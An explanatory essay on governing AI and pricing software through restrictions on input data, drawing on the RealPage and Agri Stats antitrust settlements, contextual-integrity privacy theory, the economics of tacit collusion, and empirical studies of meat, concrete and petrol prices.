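# Governing AI by restricting which information may flow into a system

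## What is an input restriction, and how does it differ from a rule about outputs?

An input restriction limits the data that people may use to train an AI system, give to it or combine inside it, while an output rule limits what the system may produce or bring about. Each applies regardless of what happens at the other end. Lawmakers use both for AI. Competition regulators have the longest experience with input restrictions, because they have long had to decide which facts rival firms may learn about each other and in what form. Since 2025 they have applied the same thinking to pricing software that learns from data.

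Suppose two landlords own apartment buildings on the same street and compete for the same tenants. Both license the same program, which recommends a rent for each vacant apartment. The program holds private lease records from both buildings, which show rents paid, discounts, renewals, and lease end dates. An input restriction would let the program use a landlord's own records and public information when it advises that landlord, but not the other landlord's private records. The program could still recommend a higher or lower rent than before, because the restriction doesn't limit the rent itself.

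A city could address the same worry with an output rule, such as a cap on rents. An inspector would then need only the rent on each lease, regardless of where the recommendation came from or what data it used, but someone would first have to decide the highest acceptable rent. Or the law could regulate conduct by forbidding the landlords to agree on rents. To enforce that rule, a prosecutor needs evidence of an understanding between them, which may not exist if the two have never spoken and each follows a program that uses both landlords' records.

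The same division appears in copyright. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examines only the input side of AI and sets aside two output questions, the copyright status of AI-generated works and liability for infringing outputs.

### Some antitrust terms

The example of the two landlords simplifies a real dispute. RealPage is the largest US supplier of commercial rent-setting software for apartment buildings. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies in January 2025. The case rests largely on section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that raises its prices on its own does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. But an agreement can violate section 1 without being about price. According to the Justice Department's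 *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with RealPage, the complaint alleged one agreement to share and use competitively sensitive information and another to use software that aligned the landlords' pricing.

RealPage is an example of a data hub, a third party that collects data from competing firms and returns reports or recommendations to them. A hub does not need machine learning. Agri Stats took figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardized them and sent them back in detailed reports. The Justice Department sued over this too, and objected in particular that restaurants and grocery stores, which had to negotiate with the processors, could not get the same information. The suit was about the effects of the exchange itself, a theory the agencies had rarely pursued, according to the law firm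 WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Plaintiffs often present such an exchange instead as evidence of a hidden price-fixing agreement.

Both disputes led to a proposed consent judgment, a court order that the government and a defendant agree to without a trial or an admission of fault. Under the Tunney Act, the government must publish the proposal and take comments for at least 60 days, and the court must then find that the order is in the public interest. After that, a company that breaks the terms risks contempt of court. The terms bind only the company that agreed to them and those acting with it. They do not establish that the Sherman Act requires the same of everyone else, and the Justice Department describes its terms for RealPage as fitted to the facts of the rental industry.

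### Four points at which a rule can act

Data move through a system like RealPage's in stages, and a rule at the first stage, collection, stops a company from gathering the data at all. Castro's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* contrasts the United States, which generally treats publicly accessible web pages as open to automated collection unless the site's owner puts up technical barriers, with the European Union, which restricts the processing of personal data even when they appear on a public website. A ban on collecting rent data would be awkward because RealPage's pricing products draw on the same property management programs that landlords use to track payments, leases and repairs, and somebody has to keep those records.

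The next step is model training, which means analysing data to create or adjust a model. The term covers both machine learning and ordinary statistical regression. One of RealPage's models predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building, and two others predict how likely a tenant is to renew an expiring lease. Training condenses many past leases into general patterns. The finished model can run without the individual records, although it still contains the patterns drawn from them.

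Runtime is when a finished model is applied to particular data to produce an answer. In the landlords' case, the software applies the model to the current state of one building and recommends a rent. A rival's record has a more immediate effect at this stage than in training. If the building across the street cut its rents yesterday and the software has access to that fact, today's recommendation can respond to it.

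The last point is disclosure to users, whether in a report, on a screen or through a consultant. Agri Stats operated mainly at this point. Its sales reports showed a processor how its price for a product compared with the national average and how much more it could earn by charging that average. The processor then drew its own conclusions, so a rule about training or runtime would not have applied.

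A regulator can restrict the same data differently in training and at runtime. The proposed RealPage judgment generally bars rivals' nonpublic data at runtime but allows them in training once they are at least a year old and the lease is no longer active. Willow Bridge, a property manager in the same suit, accepted a stricter rule for the pricing software it builds itself. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for that company bars other companies' nonpublic data both in training and at runtime, regardless of the data's age.

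### Five features a rule can limit

Few input restrictions cover a whole subject such as "rents". They usually single out data by source, aggregation, age, anonymity or geographic detail.

Source mostly means whether the data are public. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage counts information as public if the general public can readily get it, for example from a building's website, a brochure or a listing service. It also counts what a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. An asking rent is therefore public, but the rent a tenant pays after a private discount normally is not, nor are the number of visitors, the applications received or lease expiration dates. The Willow Bridge document adds that a paid subscription does not by itself make information nonpublic.

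Aggregation means combining several firms' figures into one, typically an average. How much this conceals depends on how many firms contribute. Agri Stats sometimes reported on product categories with only two participating processors. If the simple average of two prices is $3.00 and a processor's own price was $2.80, it can work out that the other price was $3.20. Regulators respond with an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of contributors, often with a cap on the share any one of them supplies. Under the proposed Agri Stats judgment, described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a subsidiary that publishes price reports may add a product category only if at least five processors contribute and none accounts for more than half of the category's sales. The cap is necessary because if one processor has 90 percent of sales, a sales-weighted average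 will usually be close to that processor's price, however many small firms also contribute.

Anonymization means removing or blurring details so that nobody can trace a record or figure to its source. It differs from aggregation, since a table can list each plant's costs separately without naming the plants. Agri Stats, by contrast, usually named each company and facility in its reports. Removing names helps, but probably less in an industry with a few large firms, where an insider may recognize a plant by its size.

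Data age is the time between an event and the use or disclosure of a record of it. Agri Stats' weekly reports contained information between 6 and 13 days old. How quickly data become stale depends on how often the terms of trade change. The Justice Department observes that information several months old may still describe the current market if contracts are renewed only every six months or once a year. Apartment leases in the United States most commonly run for 12 months, so a six-month-old lease record usually shows what the tenant is paying now.

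Geographic detail matters because tenants choose among buildings within reach of their work and family. A landlord can learn something about close competitors from the average rent in one town, but very little from a national average. The RealPage complaint used core-based statistical areas as one way to define local markets. Each is a federal unit made up of an urban centre of at least 10,000 people and the counties linked to it by commuting. A rule that admits only statewide or national patterns keeps a model from learning what is specific to one such area.

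These features interact, so a year-old record of a single lease may be less useful to a rival than last week's average for the neighbourhood, even though the average looks safer. The Justice Department treats the risks from detailed and recent data as a matter of degree, to be judged case by case, and warns that even averages and anonymized figures can harm competition. A threshold of five contributors works for price reports on meat but may not be enough elsewhere.

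### When the same fact is proper in one setting and improper in another

Properties such as source and age describe the data, but many input restrictions depend as much on who is passing the data to whom, and why. The best-known account of such rules is contextual integrity, a theory from the philosophy of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that adequate protection depends on the norms of the setting in which people gather and pass on information. Nissenbaum (2019) sets out the full theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the legitimate norms of its context.

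Judging a flow requires specifying five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the condition on which the information passes (with consent, in confidence, under a warrant, for sale). It is appropriate for a diagnosis to pass from patient to doctor in confidence, but not from the doctor to an employer. Such a leak embarrasses the patient, and patients who expect leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Yet the theory can support passing the diagnosis to public health officials, even against the patient's wishes, if that helps to contain a disease.

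Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, but concedes that critics may see them as merely serving the powerful. She answers that a norm must also hold up when we examine whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting.

The Willow Bridge terms have a similar structure, though they concern commercial data and not personal privacy. An employee may disclose or ask for nonpublic data about a building to evaluate a genuine sale or purchase of it, but the recipient may not use those data to set rents. Only the purpose differs between the two cases. Nissenbaum's original list does not include purpose separately, but she says she has grown more sympathetic to her collaborator Anupam Datta's proposal to add "use" as a parameter, partly because one company can acquire another's data by buying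 that company, even where the law would have restricted a transfer between the two.

A related problem is that two facts that are harmless apart can reveal something new when combined. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and tells the company that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the guest as the murderer. Governments began combining information in a similar way in the 1980s, when they started matching databases. By comparing a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees, officials could pick out employees who might be claiming welfare fraudulently. The agencies already had both lists, but the matching alarmed Congress, which passed the Computer Matching and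 Privacy Protection Act in 1988.

This is why many input restrictions forbid combining data but not possessing it. A company such as Willow Bridge needs lease records from many owners to manage their buildings. The proposed judgment lets it keep those records but bars its software from pooling nonpublic data from buildings with different owners to recommend rents.

### The case for input rules, and the case against

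A regulator can apply an input rule before any harm occurs, by examining which data reach a pricing program before any tenant signs a lease at the recommended rent. The regulator also does not have to work out what the rent would have been in a competitive market, which nobody can observe. The government's reasoning requires only a claim about behaviour. The Justice Department argues in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for Pinnacle, another property manager in the RealPage suit, that landlords without access to each other's nonpublic data are more likely to act independently and to compete harder on price and lease terms.

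Another reason to intervene early is that training itself can create the problem. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that a model acquires its baseline picture of the world in training, so a law meant to preserve a plurality of cultural views has to reach the training process, including the choice of data, whereas current AI law mostly governs systems at the point of application. Developers who filter hazardous material out of training data reason similarly. But the article also points out that a model could comply perfectly with European data protection law, which does restrict training data, and still make culture more uniform, so an input rule written for one harm may do nothing about another.

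The main objection to input rules is that they are indirect. Besides its claims about data, the RealPage complaint alleged that the software contained "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. A ban on rivals' data would not by itself remove such rules. The American Antitrust Institute raised a similar point in its comments on the settlement, asking the Justice Department to explain how the individual terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules (AAI, 2026).

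Input rules can also block harmless or useful work. The Justice Department accepts that shared production data can sometimes help a less efficient firm improve, though it adds that firms may invest less in innovation if rivals can copy them quickly. Castro argues more broadly that governments should act against harmful AI outputs, such as the exposure of sensitive personal information, rather than restrict the collection of public data for training. His proposal still addresses some inputs, since it would give legal protection to developers who respect websites' opt-out signals and use automated tools to filter sensitive personal information while preparing their data. Nissenbaum answers the charge that input rules are blunt by arguing that a regulator can restrict one type of recipient, one category of information or one condition of transfer and leave the rest free.

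Much of this disagreement depends on whether a harmful output is recognizable. If a chatbot prints someone's medical history, the harm is visible in the text, so an output rule can describe it. But an official who sees only a recommended rent of $2,150 cannot tell whether it came from a landlord's own vacancies or from a competitor's lease records.

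## Why can pooled data raise prices when nobody agrees on a price?

Pooled data can raise prices by reducing what a firm can expect to gain from a price cut. Suppose the two landlords on the same street each charge $2,200 and each have a few empty apartments. If one quietly drops its rent to $2,050, it fills its apartments with tenants who would otherwise have rented from the other. The advantage lasts until the second landlord finds out and cuts too, and then both earn less per apartment than before. A landlord who expects the rival to find out within a week has little reason to cut. If both reason this way, the rent stays at $2,200, even though they have never discussed it.

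Prices can stay above the competitive level without any agreement when each firm expects its rivals to punish price cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) give two conditions for it in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. The loss that rivals can inflict must outweigh the short-term gain from a price cut, and retaliating must be in the rivals' own interest. The simplest retaliation is a return to ordinary competition. They also caution that theory can identify industries where firms could sustain high prices, but is little help in predicting whether firms in a particular industry will do so.

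### How shared figures discourage price cuts

Without shared data, a firm often cannot tell that a rival has cut its price. A chicken processor that loses sales to a supermarket may have been undercut, or the supermarket's customers may simply be buying less chicken. In a model by Ivaldi and his co-authors, demand sometimes vanishes by chance. If the firms ignored every collapse in sales, each could cut its price and the others would blame bad luck. They therefore have to start a price war whenever sales collapse, even when nobody has cheated. These wars reduce the profit from collusion, and if demand vanishes more than half the time, collusion cannot last. Prompt figures on rivals' prices and output let firms distinguish a price cut from a weak market.

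The figures help only if firms believe them, since a firm that has secretly cut its price would prefer to report the old one. According to the government's complaint against Agri Stats, printed in the Federal Register (2026) with the proposed settlement, Agri Stats audited the processors' data and, under a "give-to-get" policy, gave its reports only to processors that submitted complete data for all their plants. Agri Stats boasted in a presentation that its information was more trustworthy than what processors might hear directly from competitors. Processors also checked who was taking part. After the pork producer Seaboard left the reports in 2017, a vice president at its rival Smithfield wrote to ask when Seaboard would return.

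Shared data can also raise prices without any threat of punishment, by showing a firm which of its own prices are low. Agri Stats' sales reports ranked a processor against others selling the same product. A processor that charged less than most of them knew that if it raised its price, a buyer who objected would find few cheaper suppliers. Some processors called this "chasing price". A processor with high prices could have used the same report to decide where to cut prices and win customers. But executives at some of the largest processors testified that they could not recall their companies doing so, and the government's economic expert found that increases on low-priced products were nearly twice as likely as cuts on high-priced ones. Executive pay may be part of the reason. The complaint alleges that processors tied bonuses to how their profit margins compared with competitors', which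 would have given executives little reason to sell more meat at a thinner margin.

Output data can have the same effect as price data, because restricting supply raises prices. In 2009 the chief executive of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to expand, since information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else was going to.

The Justice Department groups these effects under "market observability", the extent to which firms can see their competitors' strategic choices. It distinguishes collusion, in which firms watch for cheating and punish it, from a milder "softening" of competition, in which a firm doesn't cut its price because it expects rivals to see the cut and match it. Softening requires no understanding between the firms, even a tacit one.

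### The five features of a harmful exchange

The impact statement in the Federal Register identifies five features that made Agri Stats' exchange dangerous: the information was competitively sensitive, granular, recent, reliable and available to only one side of the market. An input restriction can limit some of these features, and they explain why the limits matter.

Sensitive information helps a firm learn about its rivals' strategic choices. Prices and output are obvious examples, but costs matter too, because a chicken processor whose feed has become cheaper can afford to lower its prices. Knowing how long a rival keeps carcasses in a scalding tank is much less useful for predicting next month's prices.

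With granular information, a firm can tell where to respond. If the national average price of chicken falls by one percent, any of a dozen processors might be responsible. Agri Stats compared products by cut, weight and packaging, almost at the level of individual stock codes, so a processor could act on a single product. Masking the data did not always help because, according to the complaint, processors could and did work out which plants the figures described. In an industry with very few firms, even a total may be too granular. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) recounts that Japan's competition authority refused to let producers of titanium sponge exchange aggregate figures because there were only two producers.

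Recent data helps a firm respond to a price cut while the cut still matters. The firm is also more willing to respond if it trusts the data, which is why the audits and the give-to-get policy were important.

The last feature, one-sided access, causes harm by giving one side an advantage in negotiations. A restaurant chain that knows it pays more than other buyers can demand a lower price, and a processor that knows it charges less than other sellers can demand a higher one. Agri Stats gave this information only to processors. One of its employees told a restaurant group that it would be bad for Agri Stats if a buyer opened negotiations with Tyson by citing Tyson's profit figures.

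Opening the reports to buyers would correct this imbalance, but processors could still use them to watch each other. The proposed settlement would therefore open the reports to the public and limit how detailed and recent the data may be.

### What the age of the data changes

A short calculation shows how much difference a delay in noticing a price cut can make. Suppose a firm earns C each month while everyone keeps prices high. If it cuts its price, it earns a larger amount, D, each month until its rivals find out k months later. They then return to ordinary competition permanently, and the firm earns only N a month.

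A firm values a future dollar less than a dollar today. Let δ be the value today of a dollar the firm expects to earn next month, so that a dollar expected in two months is worth δ². The size of δ depends on the interest rate and the chance that the market lasts. For example, if monthly interest is 0.5 percent and the market has a 4.5 percent chance of ending each month, δ is about 0.95.

Keeping the price high forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cutting it is worth D for k months and N afterwards, or

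[D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Cooperation therefore holds if C is at least D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is the firm's monthly gain while its price cut goes unnoticed, and the bottom is how far its profit falls once rivals respond. A longer delay makes δ^k smaller, so the condition is harder to meet. The fraction is one half in the special case that Ivaldi and colleagues derive, where two firms sell identical products, the firm that cuts its price takes the whole market, and competition later removes all profit.

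Suppose C is 10, D is 18 and N is 4. The fraction is 8/14, or 0.571, and cooperation continues whenever δ^k is at least 0.571.

| Delay before rivals learn of the cut | δ^k when δ = 0.95 | δ^k when δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.857 (holds) | 0.970 (holds) |
| 12 months | 0.540 (breaks) | 0.886 (holds) |
| 24 months | 0.292 (breaks) | 0.786 (holds) |
| 60 months | 0.046 (breaks) | 0.547 (breaks) |

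With δ at 0.95, cooperation is worth 200 in today's money. Cutting the price is worth about 120 if rivals find out after three months, but about 209 if they find out after a year. A 12-month delay therefore breaks the collusion, though 11 months would be enough. With δ at 0.99, the same firms can tolerate a delay of 55 months. The 0.99 value is more realistic for a stable industry, where firms have little reason besides interest to be impatient.

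The fraction also depends on the number of firms. With n firms selling identical products, it is 1 − 1/n, because a firm with a small share of the market gains more by capturing all of it. If δ is 0.99 and the data are a year old, collusion can hold among eight firms but not among nine. No single age limit can suit every market, since a one-year rule may be stricter than necessary for many impatient firms and far too weak for three patient ones.

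The calculation also assumes, most importantly, that the shared data are the only way to detect a cut. But a landlord can see asking rents on a rival's website and may notice when prospective tenants stop calling. If the landlord detects the cut this way within two months, k is two, however old the shared data are. The formula also assumes that all rivals respond at once and never return to high prices. If they did return after a few months, the punishment would be milder and cooperation harder to sustain.

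The argument also assumes that the data are accurate. When they are noisy, firms that respond quickly may start a price war over a false alarm. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, tested this in a laboratory market with two sellers. Theory suggested that collusion would be easiest at an intermediate speed of response, but the results depended heavily on whether the sellers could communicate at the start.

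The formula applies only to detecting price cuts. A processor that wants to know which of its products are cheap may still learn something from a six-month-old ranking if prices have not moved much since.

### When less information helps a cartel

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that more information does not always make collusion easier. Information helps a cartel detect cheating and set prices that suit current conditions, but it also helps a member cheat more profitably by showing where and when a price cut would pay best.

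This last effect dominates in their main result, which concerns cartels that divide up the market. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, European producers agreed to leave North America and North American producers agreed to leave Europe. Suppose each firm notices at once when an outsider enters its home market, knows enough about local demand to set its own price there, and knows its rivals' costs. It then doesn't need figures on other markets to run its own, and they mainly help it plan to enter those markets. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions, along with a more technical one, firms with better information about rivals must be more patient for the cartel to survive.

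In one of their examples, a firm that knows only total industry sales has to guess which foreign markets have strong demand, so it must choose between a low price that wins in every market and a higher one that wins only in the strong markets. If it knows each market's sales, it can choose the right price for each. With the example's illustrative costs and demand levels, and a 90 percent chance that demand in a market stays the same, knowing each market's sales raises the expected gain from invading a typical market by about a quarter.

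Some real cartels limited what their members could see. At meetings in Italy, producers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. The European copper plumbing tube cartel at first collected each producer's figures in a spreadsheet, but from 1998 it used a statistical bureau that returned only aggregates. These firms were already breaking the law, so they probably didn't limit the data to comply with it. But as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge, firms may have been more willing to report honestly if rivals saw only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky also find only a weak, statistically insignificant association between sharing coarse data and dividing up markets.

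A Japanese case gives clearer evidence of the motive. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a bidding ring that kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared defection, so they could not reliably undercut it.

This does not make detailed exchanges safe. Where firms compete for the same customers and cannot easily see each other's prices, a cartel still has serious trouble detecting cheating, and shared data help it do so. When Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for both effects, an intermediate amount of information can be best for the cartel. Their work undermines the defence, which Wolitzky described to MIT News, that firms cannot have been colluding because they shared so little.

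### A data hub that knows more than its clients

The same reasoning applies to pricing software, because a hub can use detailed data to recommend prices without showing its clients the data. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a hub that alone knows current demand and chooses what to reveal to maximize the firms' joint profit.

Firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) gives a simple example. Two firms with no costs sell identical products, and the most profitable shared price is $5 when demand is high and $3 when it is low. Total profit is then 25 or 9, an average of 17. If the firms don't know the state of demand, their best shared price is $4, which yields an average of 16, so they can gain from knowing it. But a firm that knows demand is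 high can slightly undercut the other and take nearly all of the 25 instead of half. To sustain the best price in both states, the firms need a δ of at least 0.595, compared with 0.5 if they don't know the state of demand.

The hub's best policy is to reveal the level of demand when it is low and, above a certain level, to say only that demand is high. Clients then cut prices in a weak market and charge a single high price in a strong one, without knowing when undercutting would pay most. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, at every level of demand, prices are at least as high as they would be if the hub revealed everything. A rule that only stopped a hub from showing data to its clients would therefore not solve this problem, and could even suit the hub. The rule would have to limit what the hub itself uses to make recommendations.

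They argue that RealPage broadly fits this description because it had better data than its clients and did not give them the details. However, the stated reason for withholding the details was antitrust risk, and they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld them to discourage undercutting. Their model also leaves out landlords who don't use the software.

Wang and Ye tested several disclosure policies on simulated pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. Patient algorithms earned more when they did not know demand, although theory predicts that patient firms earn more when they know it. Impatient algorithms earned more when they knew demand. Wang and Ye conclude that restricting information may strengthen collusion between patient algorithms. This is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a ban on rivals' price data, because the simulations withheld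 only information about demand and always let each algorithm see the other's previous price.

### When shared data help customers

Shared data can also correct pricing mistakes. A landlord who does not realize that demand has weakened may keep the rent too high and leave apartments empty. Better information would lead the landlord to lower the rent and house another tenant. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington counts prices that better match market conditions as a benefit of shared pricing software, one that an ordinary price-fixing agreement does not offer.

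Sharing data may even make firms compete harder. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, study markets in which firms have limited capacity, as apartment buildings do. They find that sharing occupancy data intensifies competition because firms respond to actual vacancies rather than to the average level. They also find that collusion becomes less rewarding as buildings fill up, since a nearly full building has little room for its rivals' tenants.

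The effect also depends on what the information is about. In the 2026 model by Sugaya and Wolitzky, more accurate information about the level of demand makes consumers worse off on average if demand is linear, because the firms get better at charging more when customers will pay more. Better information about the firms' shared costs helps consumers, provided the firms were already patient enough to collude without it.

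Who designs the software may matter as much as what data it uses. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) compared competing sellers that each design their own pricing algorithm with sellers that all use one designed by a third party. Sharing data raised total welfare (firms' profits plus consumers' gains) when the sellers designed their own algorithms but lowered it when the third party did. A shared designer considers how one seller's price affects the others' profits, so the same data make prices move together more closely. An input restriction based only on the data would treat the two arrangements alike.

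## What happened to prices when data sharing started or stopped?

Prices of US bacon, Danish concrete and Chilean petrol rose after competitors began to receive detailed data on each other, and prices of US pork and turkey fell after the data stopped. But petrol prices in Melbourne rose after one retailer lost access to its rivals' prices while the rivals kept their access. In some markets the result also depended on whether customers saw the same figures and used them. None of these cases is a controlled experiment, so the reliability of each estimate depends on how well the researchers ruled out other causes.

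### Meat prices with and without Agri Stats

Agri Stats collected far more than prices. When a processor signed up, a specialist visited to connect its accounts to Agri Stats' systems, which took two to three weeks. After that, the processor could send large amounts of data with little effort. The chicken data included feed costs, bird deaths, wages, processing line speeds and every sale, with its customer, product, quantity and price. It also included the number of breeder chicks each company had placed on farms, which is an early sign of supply because the chicks' offspring reach shops months later.

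Processors got the data back in "books" of several hundred pages that covered raising animals, slaughtering them, selling the meat, and profits. Sales reports came out weekly, monthly reports contained information 30 to 60 days old, and pork processors could search the previous week's data online. The sales reports compared a processor's prices with both the national average and what the top quarter of sellers charged. Account managers then went through the figures with the processor and suggested products and customers for price increases. An executive at the pork processor Smithfield summed up the advice as "Just raise your price," according to the complaint in the Federal Register.

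Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in response to private antitrust suits, which let the government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, measure how prices changed when the reports stopped. After adjusting for other influences on prices, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent when processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Bacon prices rose by over 20 percent after Agri Stats started a bacon reporting programme and fell by about 8.6 percent after it ended the programme.

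The bacon result is the more persuasive one because prices rose when the reports started and fell when they stopped, so a coincidence would have had to happen twice. But prices fell by less than they had risen. Bacon that cost $5.00 before the reports would have cost at least $6.00 with them and about $5.48 or more afterwards. Processors may have kept using what they had learned, or something else may have raised prices in the meantime.

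The pork and turkey figures need more caution. The impact statement gives only the top of the range ("up to"). The lawsuits that led Agri Stats to suspend the reports may also have made processors more careful in other ways, so the loss of data may not explain the whole fall. Agri Stats paused the reports in late 2019, so any comparison that runs into 2020 also has to separate the effect of the pause from that of the pandemic.

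Agri Stats never suspended its chicken reports, so Rysman used a different test for them. In a competitive market, unusually low prices should rise about as often as unusually high prices fall, if nothing else changes. He took the top ten and bottom ten products in a ranking from each sales report and followed their prices for one and two months. Increases on low-priced products were nearly twice as likely as cuts on high-priced ones, as mentioned in the last section. However, the test does not compare processors with and without the reports, and if costs were rising generally, increases would have outnumbered cuts anyway.

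No court weighed these estimates. The parties settled in May 2026, the month the trial was due to take place, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). The complaint records that Agri Stats' president defended its refusal to sell the reports to meat buyers by saying that the producers were its customers and that the company did not get in the way of their relationship with buyers.

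### Petrol prices after one retailer lost access

Informed Sources, a data hub for petrol retailers, gave its Australian subscribers each other's prices at every station, updated every 15 or 30 minutes, but did not give drivers the same access. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by the economist David Byrne on how retailers in Melbourne used the platform between 2007 and 2013. They bargained through the timing of price increases, without speaking. Coles and BP would raise prices first, and smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, could wait a few hours and win customers before following. When a smaller retailer waited too long, the dominant one would abandon the increase, and on one occasion it sold petrol below wholesale cost for four weeks. The retailers took about five years to reach a stable arrangement, which left margins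 about 30 percent higher than at the start.

Australia's competition authority sued Informed Sources and five retailers in 2014. Under settlements in December 2015, Coles agreed to leave the platform when its contract expired in April 2016, while BP, Caltex, Woolworths and 7-Eleven could stay. Informed Sources also had to offer its data to third parties, such as the makers of price-comparison apps. The apps available to drivers hardly changed, however. The authority welcomed Coles's departure as a big step towards more competition.

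In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite. They used daily prices from several hundred Melbourne stations between May 2015 and December 2017 to compare each station's margin over the wholesale price before and after Coles left. Margins averaged about 11 cents a litre over the whole period. The table shows the estimated changes after Coles left.

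| | Coles | The four remaining retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per litre (Australian cents) | up 5.9 | up 3.4 |
| Market share | down 33 percent | up 45 percent on average |
| Average daily profit | up 4 percent | up 38 to 77 percent |

Part of the explanation is that the four remaining retailers could still see most of Coles's prices. As soon as Coles stopped uploading them, Informed Sources sent people to read the prices at 75 Coles stations every day. Two months later it was checking 98. Coles had no comparable source of information on its rivals, and began to go several days without changing its prices.

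A firm that is slow to change its price can raise prices throughout a market. Suppose two petrol stations have the same cost, c, and drivers prefer the nearer one. Let t measure how strongly they prefer it. If both stations set prices at the same moment, each charges c + t, or 108 cents if c is 100 cents and t is 8. Now suppose the first station must commit to a price, and the second sees that price before choosing its own. The first knows that if it charges more, the second will too. In the model that Byrne and his co-authors use, the first charges c + 3t/2, or 112 cents, and the second charges c + 5t/4, or 110 cents. The first station's share of customers falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, but both stations earn more, and the second gains more than the first. The changes in Melbourne followed this pattern.

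The daily data and the sudden change make this unusually strong evidence about timing. But Coles left the platform nationwide, so there was no unaffected Australian city to compare with Melbourne, and prices in Sydney changed similarly. Coles's prices also began to diverge from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract expired. The researchers suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data early. Their profit figures depend on a model of where drivers buy petrol. Three of the researchers had worked on the court case, two for the competition authority and one for 7-Eleven.

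The Melbourne result shows what can happen when a restriction cuts off one firm, not what would happen if nobody had the data. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024) that removing only one participant may not disrupt coordination. Their follow-up work suggests that cutting off more than one firm could disrupt it and benefit consumers, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Restricting the hub avoids part of the problem because the restriction applies to all the hub's clients at once. It still needs to cover substitute sources, such as people sent to read prices at the roadside.

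### When buyers can see the data too

If data that only sellers see can raise prices, regulators might try publishing it. Denmark's Competition Council did this with ready-mixed concrete. Producers posted list prices but gave customers secret discounts that averaged 25 to 31 percent of the list price. In October 1993 the council decided to collect the prices customers actually paid at 18 plants in three regions and publish them for each plant. It expected builders to use the figures to bargain for lower prices.

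Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examined the four plants that served Aarhus. The council published its first figures, for January 1994, on 8 April. Between April and July, prices at these plants jumped by 20 to 25 percent. Before publication, prices had varied by as much as 30 percent around the average, but by the end of the study the biggest discounts had disappeared and prices were within about 2 to 4 percent of the average.

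Albaek and his co-authors considered whether a building boom could explain the price rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage was unlikely, because plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994. Wages barely moved, and the price of cement fell.

The regional differences also suggest that publication caused the price increases. Concrete sets within hours, so plants compete only with others nearby. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

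The main weakness is the lack of a baseline. The council refused to release the prices it had collected before January 1994, and the researchers had no figures from regions where it published nothing. They also had only seven observations for each plant. Still, the case suggests that data can affect prices even when it isn't very recent. The Danish figures were about three months old when they came out, but they named each producer and came from a government body that had checked invoices. The producers' trade association told the researchers that it received no price reports from its members, and a voluntary scheme might not have produced credible figures.

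Publishing the data did not help Danish builders, even though they were professional buyers, and it had mixed results for drivers in Chile. In 2012 the Chilean government required petrol stations to post every price change on a public website within 15 minutes. The website covered Santiago from March and the rest of the country by July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) used data for six cities from 2010 to 2013 to compare stations already on the website with stations in regions not yet covered. He found that disclosure raised margins by about 9 percent on average.

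The average combined large differences between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by around 12 percent in the poorest areas but fell by about 4 percent in the richest. Luco also had records of where people used a smartphone app to look up petrol prices. Margins rose where people made few searches, and grew less or fell where they made many. Once he took searches into account, the relationship between income and the change in margins was no longer statistically significant.

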